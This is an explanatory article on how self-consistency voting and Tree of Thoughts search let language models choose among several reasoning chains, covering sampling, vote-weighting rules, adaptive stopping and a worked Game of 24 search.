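# Self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts: how language models choose among several lines of reasoning, and when their voting rules fail

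## Chains of thought, repeated sampling and the choice of one answer

Self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts are two methods for getting better answers from a large language model without training it further. Normally, the model reasons once and answers. Both methods make it follow several lines of reasoning on the same question, then use a rule to choose one result. Researchers first tried them on tasks that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems and number puzzles.

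### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end of the output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

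Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the model picks a token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines a token's softmax probability as e^(score ÷ temperature), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidate tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67% chance at a temperature of 1. Its chance rises to 87% at 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2.

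Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Because it chooses one token at a time, it can miss the most probable output as a whole. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding takes A. But if the best continuation of A has probability 0.5 and the best continuation of B has 0.9, the path through B is more probable (0.36 against 0.30).

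Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, and a complete output drawn this way is called a sample. Two samples from the same prompt can differ in wording, method and final answer. As the temperature approaches zero, these differences disappear and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, because a very unlikely token can spoil the text that follows.

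The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that a temperature of 0 worked best when their model had one guess per problem, and 0.7 when it had 100. A higher temperature makes the guesses more varied, so the model wastes fewer of its 100 guesses repeating itself, but with a single guess that variety only adds risk.

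### Reasoning in writing

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a prompt alone could make a model reason this way. For most of their arithmetic tests, they placed eight worked examples with short written solutions before the question, and the model followed the same pattern in its answer.

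In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. When shown examples with only a question and an answer, the model answered 27. When shown examples with written solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps mattered. When the model produced a row of dots instead of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as it did without any reasoning. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps before the answer, not just on producing a longer output.

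Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. Similarly, in an earlier paper, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), models became less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting is now mostly obsolete, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn in training to write long chains and need no worked examples in the prompt.

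### Why a single chain is fragile

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one chain and one answer per question. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model continues from any mistake it has already made. If the cafeteria solution had begun with 23 − 20 = 4, the next line would probably have been 4 + 6 = 10, which is correct addition but the wrong answer to the question.

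Small risks of error add up over a long chain. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and no later step corrects an error, a two-step solution is right 90% of the time and an eight-step solution only 66% of the time. These figures are only rough, because real steps are not equally hard or independent. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in wrong answers, they judged 46% to be almost correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a slip in calculation or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

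Reasoning models can in principle notice a mistake and go back. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how well two small open models do this on competition mathematics. They cut each chain off after its first step and made the model answer at once, to see whether that step already led to the right result. For one of the models, full chains were on average 40% less accurate when the first step led to a wrong result. Some of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both bad first steps and bad final answers, but a gap of 33% remained even among the easier questions.

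Liao and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence of cause. They gave the models a correct solution as the first step, with the stated answer removed, and had them continue reasoning. They then repeated the test after changing the result inside that solution by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other. A nearly complete solution with a false result is perhaps more misleading than an ordinary slip, so these figures may overstate the harm that ordinary slips do.

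Similar failures occur in the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes 20 attempts by the model to find a path through a network. In 15 of them, the model left out a connection it had listed earlier, then reasoned consistently along the wrong branch. The paper attributes most of the failures to such early omissions.

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly even after one of its chains has failed. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another AI model, with human checks, to mark where the chains of a small reasoning model first went wrong. More than 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the chain. When the researchers went back to the last valid step and sampled several new continuations, at least one reached the correct answer for over 20% of the failed chains.

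### Many samples, one answer

Sampling a model repeatedly creates a new problem, which is how to choose among its answers. Suppose that a model answers one question ten times and the correct answer is 18. Two chains end in 18, four end in 14, and the other four end in 12, 16, 20 and 26. The answers alone are not enough to identify the two correct chains, and a chain picked at random has a one in five chance of being correct.

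Coverage, which many papers write as pass@n, is the share of questions for which at least one of n samples is correct. Selection means returning one answer from the samples without knowing which is correct. The question above counts as a success for coverage, but it counts as a success for selection only if the returned answer is 18.

Coverage, the chance that at least one of n samples is right, is much easier to raise. If each sample independently has a 20% chance of being right, coverage is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89% for ten samples and above 99.9% for 40.

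Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this formula overestimates coverage when it is applied to the average accuracy on a whole benchmark, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and no chance on the others, its average accuracy is 20%, but its coverage reaches about 50% after ten samples and stays there.

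Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems, with 16 samples per problem. The most common answer was correct 78.4% of the time, while a correct answer appeared somewhere among the samples 87.7% of the time. Better selection could therefore have raised accuracy by at most about nine points. When the most common answer was wrong, the correct one was present in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, every sample was wrong, so no method that only chooses among the samples could have succeeded.

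### Votes and verifiers

The simplest way to select an answer is a plurality vote, which returns the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes. A majority needs more than half. In the example above, 14 wins the plurality with four votes out of ten, and no answer has a majority. The vote therefore returns a wrong answer although coverage is perfect. If the eight wrong chains had ended in eight different numbers, the correct answer, 18, would have won with its two votes. The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on how often the model is right.

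Many researchers, including Ma and Zhang, do not distinguish between the two terms and write "majority vote" for the most frequent answer, whatever its share of the votes.

A verifier is anything outside the vote that evaluates an answer, such as a test suite for code, a program that checks formal proofs, or a model trained to score solutions. Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. In the example, best-of-n with a good verifier would return 18 even if most chains had ended in 14.

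Cobbe and colleagues built an early trained verifier. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem from one model and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained another model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For a new problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimated probability. On GSM8K, with enough training data, this improved accuracy about as much as using a model 30 times the size.

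One weakness of their verifier came from its training labels, which marked a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning. With the smaller of their two models, accuracy rose as they drew up to about 400 solutions per problem, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

A sound verifier would pick out a correct answer whenever the samples included one, but few tasks have such a verifier. Bay and Yearick list three exceptions: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof checker, and numerical answers with a key. They add that even a test suite can pass a faulty program. Answer keys are useful for benchmarks but not in ordinary use, because someone who already has the key doesn't need to ask the model.

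### The standard benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from four sets of questions with short answers that a program can check.

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the answer is a whole number. A typical problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen (six).
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, and the answer is a short number or expression, such as 7 or (1 − √2)/2.
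- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition of 15 hard problems in three hours, and according to its organiser, the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the answer is one of four options.

To count votes, a program has to recognise when two chains reach the same answer. This is easy with whole numbers, but in MATH the same value can appear as 0.5 or 1/2, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules that treat such forms as equal. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that the choice of rules can shift a model's accuracy on MATH by up to 5%.

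Agreement between chains is weaker evidence that an answer is right when a question has few possible answers. Two chains that guess blindly will agree about once in a thousand times on AIME, but once in four on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. Blind guessing on GPQA Diamond also scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% on the larger GPQA set from which the Diamond questions come, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

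These tests are now largely too easy for the strongest models. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and the top score on its list in September 2026 was 95.45% (Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*). Choosing among answers can add little to the score of a model that already gets nearly every question right, so a gain measured on an older or smaller model may be much larger than the gain possible with today's strongest models.

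*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose partial solutions, judge them, and continue only from those it judges best. Neither method requires an answer key or a separately trained scoring model.

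## How self-consistency counts answers

Self-consistency keeps the chain-of-thought prompt and changes only what happens after it. Wang and colleagues gave their models the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had used.

### The procedure

1. Write a prompt with worked examples, each ending in the words "The answer is" and the answer, and add the question.
2. Sample m chains independently. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question in their main experiments. With PaLM-540B, they used a temperature of 0.7 and limited each draw to the 40 most probable tokens.
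3. Extract the final answer from each chain and set the reasoning aside.
4. Count how many chains gave each answer.
5. Return the answer with the highest count.

Self-consistency returns argmax_a Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the answer from chain i and the sum runs over all m chains. The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. Argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

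In one question, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains got the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

Suppose that ten samples end in 25, 40, 25, 45, 40, 25, 40, 25, 35 and 40. The correct answer, 25, and the wrong answer 40 have four votes each, and 45 and 35 have one each. The formula does not break this tie. In *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) assume a random choice between the leaders, which would be right half the time here. An eleventh sample ending in 25 or 40 would decide the vote for that answer. An odd number of samples can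 also tie, since nine votes can split four, four and one.

Wang and colleagues describe the count as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means finding an answer's total probability by adding up the probabilities of all the chains that end in it, whatever route they take. Nobody can list all these chains, but sampling draws each one in proportion to its probability, so an answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability. The winner of the vote is a guess at the model's modal answer, the one with the highest total probability.

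The most common answer can differ from the answer of the most probable chain. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 10% and ends in 40, and other chains ending in 40 add another 20%. Suppose also that hundreds of differently worded chains end in 25, each with a probability below 1% but with a combined probability of 45%. A vote over many sampled chains will then almost always choose 25.

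The quality of the reasoning also doesn't affect the count. When PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, one chain correctly answered no and counted as a full vote, even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, it got the two cities' populations slightly wrong.

### When two answers count as the same

A simple program, called the parser, extracts the answers. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is", and for commonsense questions they took all the text after those words. This works because the model usually copies the format of the worked examples.

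A parser that compares answers as text can split the vote between different ways of writing the same answer. Suppose three chains end in 0.5, three in 1/2 and four in 2. Here 2 wins with four votes. If the program first converts the fractions to decimals, 0.5 wins by six votes to four.

Names cause the same problem. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows 99 sampled answers to the question of who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen king" received 47 votes, the correct "dean koontz" 42, and "steven king" one. Merging the two spellings of King's name would only have increased the wrong answer's lead, but with a closer count it could have changed the winner.

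Programs need a different test, because differently written programs can do the same thing. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) ran each sampled program on a set of test inputs and treated two programs as the same answer only if all their outputs matched. They warn that this can exaggerate disagreement, since programs whose outputs differ on a single input count as entirely different answers.

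Wang and colleagues state that self-consistency applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set. The set can be very large, such as all whole numbers, but there must be a clear way to tell whether two answers are the same. Ten sampled essays would normally all differ, so each would get one vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of agreement between two outputs.

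### Counting votes or weighting them

A vote gives every chain the same weight, even though the model assigns some chains a higher probability than others. Wang and colleagues tested whether those probabilities could improve the choice of answer. The table gives PaLM-540B's accuracy in percent on GSM8K, on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) and on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

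| Rule | Score of each answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | No score, one chain only | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Plurality vote | Number of chains | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Normalized weighted sum | Sum of length-normalized probabilities | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Unnormalized weighted sum | Sum of full chain probabilities | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Unnormalized weighted average | Unnormalized sum divided by number of chains | 56.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
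| Normalized weighted average | Normalized sum divided by number of chains | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

A chain's full probability, the product of its token probabilities, shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a chain of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.005 and a chain of 100 tokens about 0.00003, so the shorter chain adds as much to an answer's total as almost 200 of the longer ones. With 40 samples, the single most probable chain often determines which answer has the largest unnormalized sum. This probably explains why the unnormalized sum does little better than greedy decoding on GSM8K and worse on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues also tried returning the answer of the most probable sampled chain, using a GPT-3 model, and this gained much less than the vote.

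Length normalization removes this penalty. It averages the logarithms of a chain's token probabilities and converts the result back to a probability: exp((1/K) Σ log P(t_k)), where K is the number of tokens and P(t_k) is the probability of token k given everything before it. Both chains in the example above have a weight of 0.9 after normalization.

Normalized weights hardly change the result because they are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM-540B gave its chains very similar normalized probabilities, whether the chains were right or wrong, so each answer's weighted sum is almost its vote count multiplied by a constant. To overturn a four-to-three lead, the three chains would need an average weight more than a third higher than that of the other four.

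Averaging lowers accuracy much more, because dividing by the number of chains removes the effect of how many chains agree. Suppose nine chains end in 25 with an average weight of 0.90, and one chain ends in 45 with a weight of 0.91. The sum is 8.1 for 25 and 0.91 for 45, but the average favours 45. This rule gives rare answers an advantage, because a single chain can easily have an unusually high weight, while the average of nine chains stays close to a typical weight. The unnormalized average lowers accuracy less, probably because the probabilities of full chains differ so widely that dividing by a count of at most 40 seldom changes the order.

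Weighting the votes can help when right and wrong chains get different weights. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after three quarters of its length, had the model write the ending again, and gave more weight to answers that reappeared. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a hard science benchmark, correct answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. Across their tests, the weighted vote typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to match the accuracy at which the plain vote levelled off, even counting the tokens used for the rewritten endings.

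Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking model to score answers by five features, including each answer's share of the votes. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranking model did better with 18 samples than the plain vote did with 99. Unlike the plain vote, it must be trained on questions with known answers.

### Why sampled chains make good voters

Voting over several outputs can correct errors only if the outputs do not all contain the same ones. Beam search is therefore a poor way to generate those outputs. It extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable ones after each token, so the finished outputs often differ only in small details.

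Wang and colleagues compared voting over sampled chains with voting over beam-search chains, using UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. With ten chains each, the vote over sampled chains scored 25.3% and the vote over beam-search chains scored 21.2%. The top beam alone scored 16.1%. Sampling gave the better vote even though a single sampled chain scored 19.7%, below the 23.6% of a single greedy chain.

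The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because AQuA questions have five options and blind guessing scores 20%. The differences were even smaller on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. With ten chains, sampling scored 12.3% and voting over beams scored 11.4%. With five chains, sampling scored slightly lower than voting over beams.

The comparison with prompt ensembles is more convincing. Here, Wang and colleagues varied the prompt, either by reordering the worked examples or by writing new ones, and took one greedy chain from each version. With 40 voters in every case, PaLM-540B scored as follows on GSM8K:

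- 59.6% with 40 orderings of the examples
- 58.9% with 40 sets of examples
- 74.4% with 40 chains sampled from one prompt.

Compared with the 56.5% scored by a single greedy chain, changing the prompt gained about three points and sampling gained 18. Combining them gave 75.4% with different sets of examples and 73.8% with different orderings, so varying the prompt added little once the chains were sampled. A likely reason is that greedy decoding often leads to the same mistake even when the examples change.

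Wang and colleagues also combined different models. PaLM-540B and the weaker LaMDA-137B together scored 36.9% on GSM8K, while PaLM-540B alone scored 56.5% and LaMDA-137B alone scored 17.1%. However, this result is weak evidence about the value of mixing models, because two voters can only agree or tie. If a random choice settles each tie, the expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, which here is 36.8%.

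### Stopping when the leader is clear

Taking a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions. If the first ten chains all end in 25, another 30 are very unlikely to change the winning answer. Aggarwal and colleagues' Adaptive-Consistency method checks the count after every sample and stops once the leading answer seems unlikely to be overtaken, or when it reaches a maximum such as 40 samples.

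The check uses only the two highest counts, v1 for the leader and v2 for the runner-up. Let θ be the leader's true share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers. The rule starts with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the votes, θ has a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters v1 + 1 and v2 + 1. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is above one half exceeds a threshold, which Aggarwal and colleagues set at 95%.

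When the runner-up has no votes, this probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v1 + 1). Three matching answers give 93.75%, which is not enough, but four give 96.9%, so sampling stops. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two. In the tied example about Henry, the probability is exactly 50%, so sampling continues.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a fuller calculation that compares the leader with every other answer at once. It was about as accurate but took 101 milliseconds per check instead of 0.03. Both are negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a chain.

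Across 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks and three models, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote over a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The largest reduction, 7.9 times, came on true-or-false logic expressions, where few different answers are possible. The reduction also depended on the model. Adaptive-Consistency averaged 10 samples per question with GPT-3.5-Turbo, instead of 40, and about 22 with the weaker Vicuna-13B.

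A 40-sample vote uses a lot of compute for a baseline, and Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 chains, which gave most of the gain. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at the same average number of samples per question. When that average was ten, the adaptive vote was about three points more accurate on GSM8K, because it drew fewer samples on easy questions and more on those where the chains disagreed.

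The savings are smaller on hard questions. In *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer open models with at most 16 samples per question. Adaptive-Consistency saved between 49% and 71% of the computation on GSM8K, close to the 75% it would save if every question stopped after four samples. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level problems, it saved only 7% to 34%. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, an alternative that draws chains in groups of four and stops when a whole group agrees, saved slightly less in most cases.

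Kim and colleagues' own method also uses the model's token probabilities. It accepts the first chain if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise gives confident chains more weight in the Beta calculation. This raised the savings to 59–79% on GSM8K and 22–40% on Omni-Math. Accuracy was at most 1.4 points below the full vote's across all four benchmarks. These figures are for the version that needs no labelled examples. That version sets its confidence threshold from the scores of the whole batch of test questions, so it is not directly suited to a single new question. Another confidence-based stopping rule, from *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), reduced the average number of samples from 16 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy.

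The Beta rule can find the modal answer more or less often than its threshold suggests. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) simulated a model that gives its modal answer half the time, a second answer 20% of the time and six others the remaining 30%. With a 95% threshold, the rule found the modal answer in 99.5% of runs but used almost 25 samples. With a 70% threshold, it found the modal answer only half the time, because a single vote gives 75% by the formula above and so the rule always stopped after one sample.

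Huang and colleagues solve this by using knowledge of how the model's answers are usually distributed. Their rule tracks the most common answer, the second most common, and all others combined. In the simulation, it needed about 12 samples at the 95% threshold and found the modal answer in 96.4% of runs, but it had been given the true probabilities. In a more realistic test on CommonsenseQA, the rule used typical distributions estimated from other questions. At a 99% threshold, it reduced the samples per question from 8.0 to 6.2 with one model and from 12.0 to 9.1 with another, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in each case.

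Some rules aim for a formal guarantee. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two such rules. MMC certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, while CITE certifies only that it is more probable than any other. The difference matters for a question like Henry's. If the most probable answer has a probability of 45%, CITE can eventually certify it, but MMC should not, however many samples it uses.

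Feng and colleagues share one budget among many questions instead of stopping each question separately. Their method, Blend-ASC, gives the next sample to a question whose leading answer is still uncertain. At a temperature of 0.8, it matched fixed votes of 64 and 128 samples with about 6.8 times fewer samples. At a temperature of 1.0, where answers vary more, it used three to four times fewer. These figures cover only questions whose most common answer is correct. On other questions, a more efficient rule reaches the wrong answer sooner. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise expect their method to fail wherever the full vote fails.

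Generating fewer chains can take longer than generating many. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that most stopping rules generate chains one after another, and each chain must finish before the next check. If a chain takes 30 seconds, eight chains in sequence take four minutes, while a system with enough hardware could run all 40 at once in about 30 seconds. Generating chains in small groups shortens the wait but may produce a few more chains than the vote needs.

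## How Tree of Thoughts scores and selects partial solutions

Self-consistency uses a chain only after it is complete, so a chain that goes wrong in its first line takes about as much computation as a correct one. Tree of Thoughts (ToT) lets the model abandon such a chain early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed it for problems in which an early choice can make a solution impossible. On one of their number puzzles, about 60% of GPT-4's single chains had already failed after the first equation.

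The underlying idea dates from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree. Each point in the tree is a partial solution and each branch a possible next step, and the solver uses a rule of thumb, or heuristic, to choose which branch to try. Programmers wrote the heuristic for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own. In ToT, the heuristic is the language model's own written judgment, which needs no extra training.

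### Four design choices

A thought is one intermediate step, and a state is the problem together with the thoughts chosen so far. To use Tree of Thoughts on a new task, a designer must choose the size of a thought, a way to generate thoughts, a way to evaluate states and a search algorithm. Yao and colleagues made these choices differently for each of their three tasks.

| | Game of 24 | Creative Writing | Mini crosswords |
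|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Four numbers | Four random sentences | Ten clues |
| Output | An equation that equals 24 | Four paragraphs, each ending in one of the sentences | A 5 × 5 grid of letters |
| Thought | One equation | A writing plan | A word for one clue |
| Thoughts before the output | 3 | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Generation | A proposed list | Five independent samples | Proposed lists, requested five times |
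| Evaluation | Value prompt, three ratings per state | Vote prompt, five votes | Value prompt, one rating per clue |
| Search | Breadth-first, keeping five states | Breadth-first, keeping one state | Depth-first, at most 100 steps |

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good alternatives, but large enough for it to evaluate whether each one helps. A single token is usually too small to evaluate, and a whole book is too large to write coherently in one go.

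The best way to generate thoughts depends on their length. Independent samples from the same prompt work well for paragraphs, because two sampled paragraphs will rarely be the same. Short thoughts, such as a single equation, would often repeat across independent samples, so Yao and colleagues generate them with a "propose prompt", which asks for a list of different next steps in one output. The model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid duplicates.

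### Rating one state or comparing several

A value prompt has the model rate one state. In Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, so the model judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The possible ratings in the paper are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", but the middle rating for this game is "likely" in the code and prompts that Yao (2023) published as *tree of thought llm*.

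The value prompt contains eight worked examples. In one, the remaining numbers are 10 and 14, which add to 24, so the rating is "sure". In another, none of the four operations on 11 and 12 gives 24, so the rating is "impossible". In a third, the rating for 1, 3 and 3 is "impossible" because the numbers are too small. The model is therefore supposed to try a few combinations and also judge roughly whether the numbers are the right size to reach 24.

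"Likely" is a weak rating, given when a quick trial finds no solution but the numbers are in a reasonable range. Two of the worked examples get this rating: 5, 7 and 8, which cannot make 24, and 5, 6 and 6, which can (5 × 6 − 6). The sample solution in Yao's instructions goes through the state 5, 6, 6.

A vote prompt contains all the candidate states and an instruction to analyse each one, then name the best. The state named in the answer scores 1 and every other state scores 0. Repeating the prompt and adding up the scores gives a vote count for each state.

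Yao and colleagues have the model rate each state separately in Game of 24 because a little arithmetic often shows whether a state is good. Whether three numbers can make 24 does not depend on the other candidates. There is no such test for the coherence of a future passage, and a model asked to rate five sensible plans separately might call them all good. Yao and colleagues consider it more natural to compare the plans and choose one.

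A search that rates states can reject every state whose rating is too low, but a vote always has a winner, even if all the candidates are poor. A vote prompt must also contain every candidate, so it becomes long when there are many.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search develops several states side by side, one step at a time:

1. Start with the problem as the only state.
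2. Generate possible next thoughts for each state, and add each thought to its state to form a new one.
3. Evaluate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of thoughts, then write the output from the state with the highest score.

This search resembles beam search, except that ToT ranks partial outputs by the model's judgment after every thought, not by their probability after every token. The search never returns to a state it has dropped. A larger width b makes it less likely to drop a good state, but the model has to generate and evaluate more thoughts.

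Depth-first search follows one line of reasoning as far as it can before trying another:

1. Generate possible next thoughts for the current state and sort them, with the most promising first.
2. Evaluate the state that the first thought leads to. If its score is no higher than a threshold, prune it, which means skipping it and everything that could follow from it.
3. If its score is above the threshold, move to that state and repeat from step 1.
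4. When a state has no candidates left, go back to the state before it and try the next candidate there. This is called backtracking.
5. Record an output whenever the search reaches the full number of thoughts.

Depth-first search can find a solution without examining most of the tree. It can also recover from a bad first choice if it has not pruned the better alternative. Breadth-first search keeps b states whenever there are enough candidates, but depth-first search can reject every candidate at a given point.

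### A worked puzzle: 4, 9, 10 and 13

Yao and colleagues took their Game of 24 puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. They tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. An answer counted as correct if it was a valid equation that equalled 24 and used each of the four given numbers exactly once.

The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 illustrates the search, although it would be an unfair test because some of the prompts include it as a solved example. The model first generates possible steps from the propose prompt. The prompt's one worked example lists eight steps for another puzzle, but the model can write more or fewer. Each step combines two numbers and shows which numbers are left, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)".

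The model then rates each new state three times. The published code counts "sure" as 20, "likely" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001, and adds up the three numbers. The ratings in the table below are invented, but the scores follow the code.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | sure, sure, sure | 60 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes | sure, sure, likely | 41 |
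| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes | sure, likely, likely | 22 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No | likely, likely, likely | 3 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 |
| 4 + 13 = 17 | 9, 10, 17 | No | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 |

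With a width of five, the search keeps the first five states. One of them, 5, 10, 13, is a dead end, but it ranks above 4, 13, 19, which can make 24 because 4 × (19 − 13) = 24. With a width of four, the search would have kept the dead end and dropped 4, 13, 19, but it could still have made 24 from any of the other three states it kept.

A comment in the code describes the values 20, 1 and 0.001 as "ad hoc". As long as one "sure" counts for more than three "likely" ratings, the code ranks states by their number of "sure" ratings and breaks ties by the number of "likely" ratings, so the exact values don't affect which states survive. They would matter under another option in the code, which draws states at random in proportion to their scores. With the scores in the table, this option would give 13 − 9 = 4 a 47% chance on each draw, and it could choose the same state more than once.

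In the second round, the model proposes next steps for each of the five states. From 4, 4, 10, it can compute 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. From 6, 9, 13, it can compute 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6. The code then ranks all the new states together and keeps the best five, so all five could come from the same first step.

In the third round, 4 × 6 = 24 leaves only the number 24. The model then receives a prompt containing the original puzzle and the three steps, and writes a single equation, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. In response to a final value prompt, it judges whether this equation uses every number once and equals 24.

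The last check is important because the earlier value prompts contain only the remaining numbers. If the model had written 13 − 9 = 5, the next value prompt would have listed 4, 5 and 10, with no sign that the subtraction was wrong.

With a width of five, GPT-4 solved 74% of the test puzzles, compared with 4% using a single chain. It solved 69% in a later run with the published code.

### What real ratings look like

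Hugging Face's tutorial *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) includes the full scores from a GPT-4 search on the puzzle 1, 1, 1, 8. The model proposed seven first steps. Adding all three ones, which leaves 3 and 8, scored 60. Adding two of them, which leaves 1, 2 and 8, scored 21.001, which means the model gave that state all three possible ratings. The other five steps each scored 0.003 because every rating was "impossible".

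The search still kept three of those five hopeless states, because it had to keep five states and only two candidates were better. It took the three that the model had listed first. Yao and colleagues suggest saving computation by keeping fewer states when the model rates some of them "impossible".

Some of the later ratings were wrong. Three states had only a 6 left, which can never become 24, but the model answered "sure" in three of their nine ratings, and two of the states reached the next round. The correct state scored 60, and the search still found the right equation. Yao's code stores the ratings for each set of remaining numbers and reuses them, so it would have given all three states the same score. This saves computation, but one unlucky set of ratings then affects every state with those numbers.

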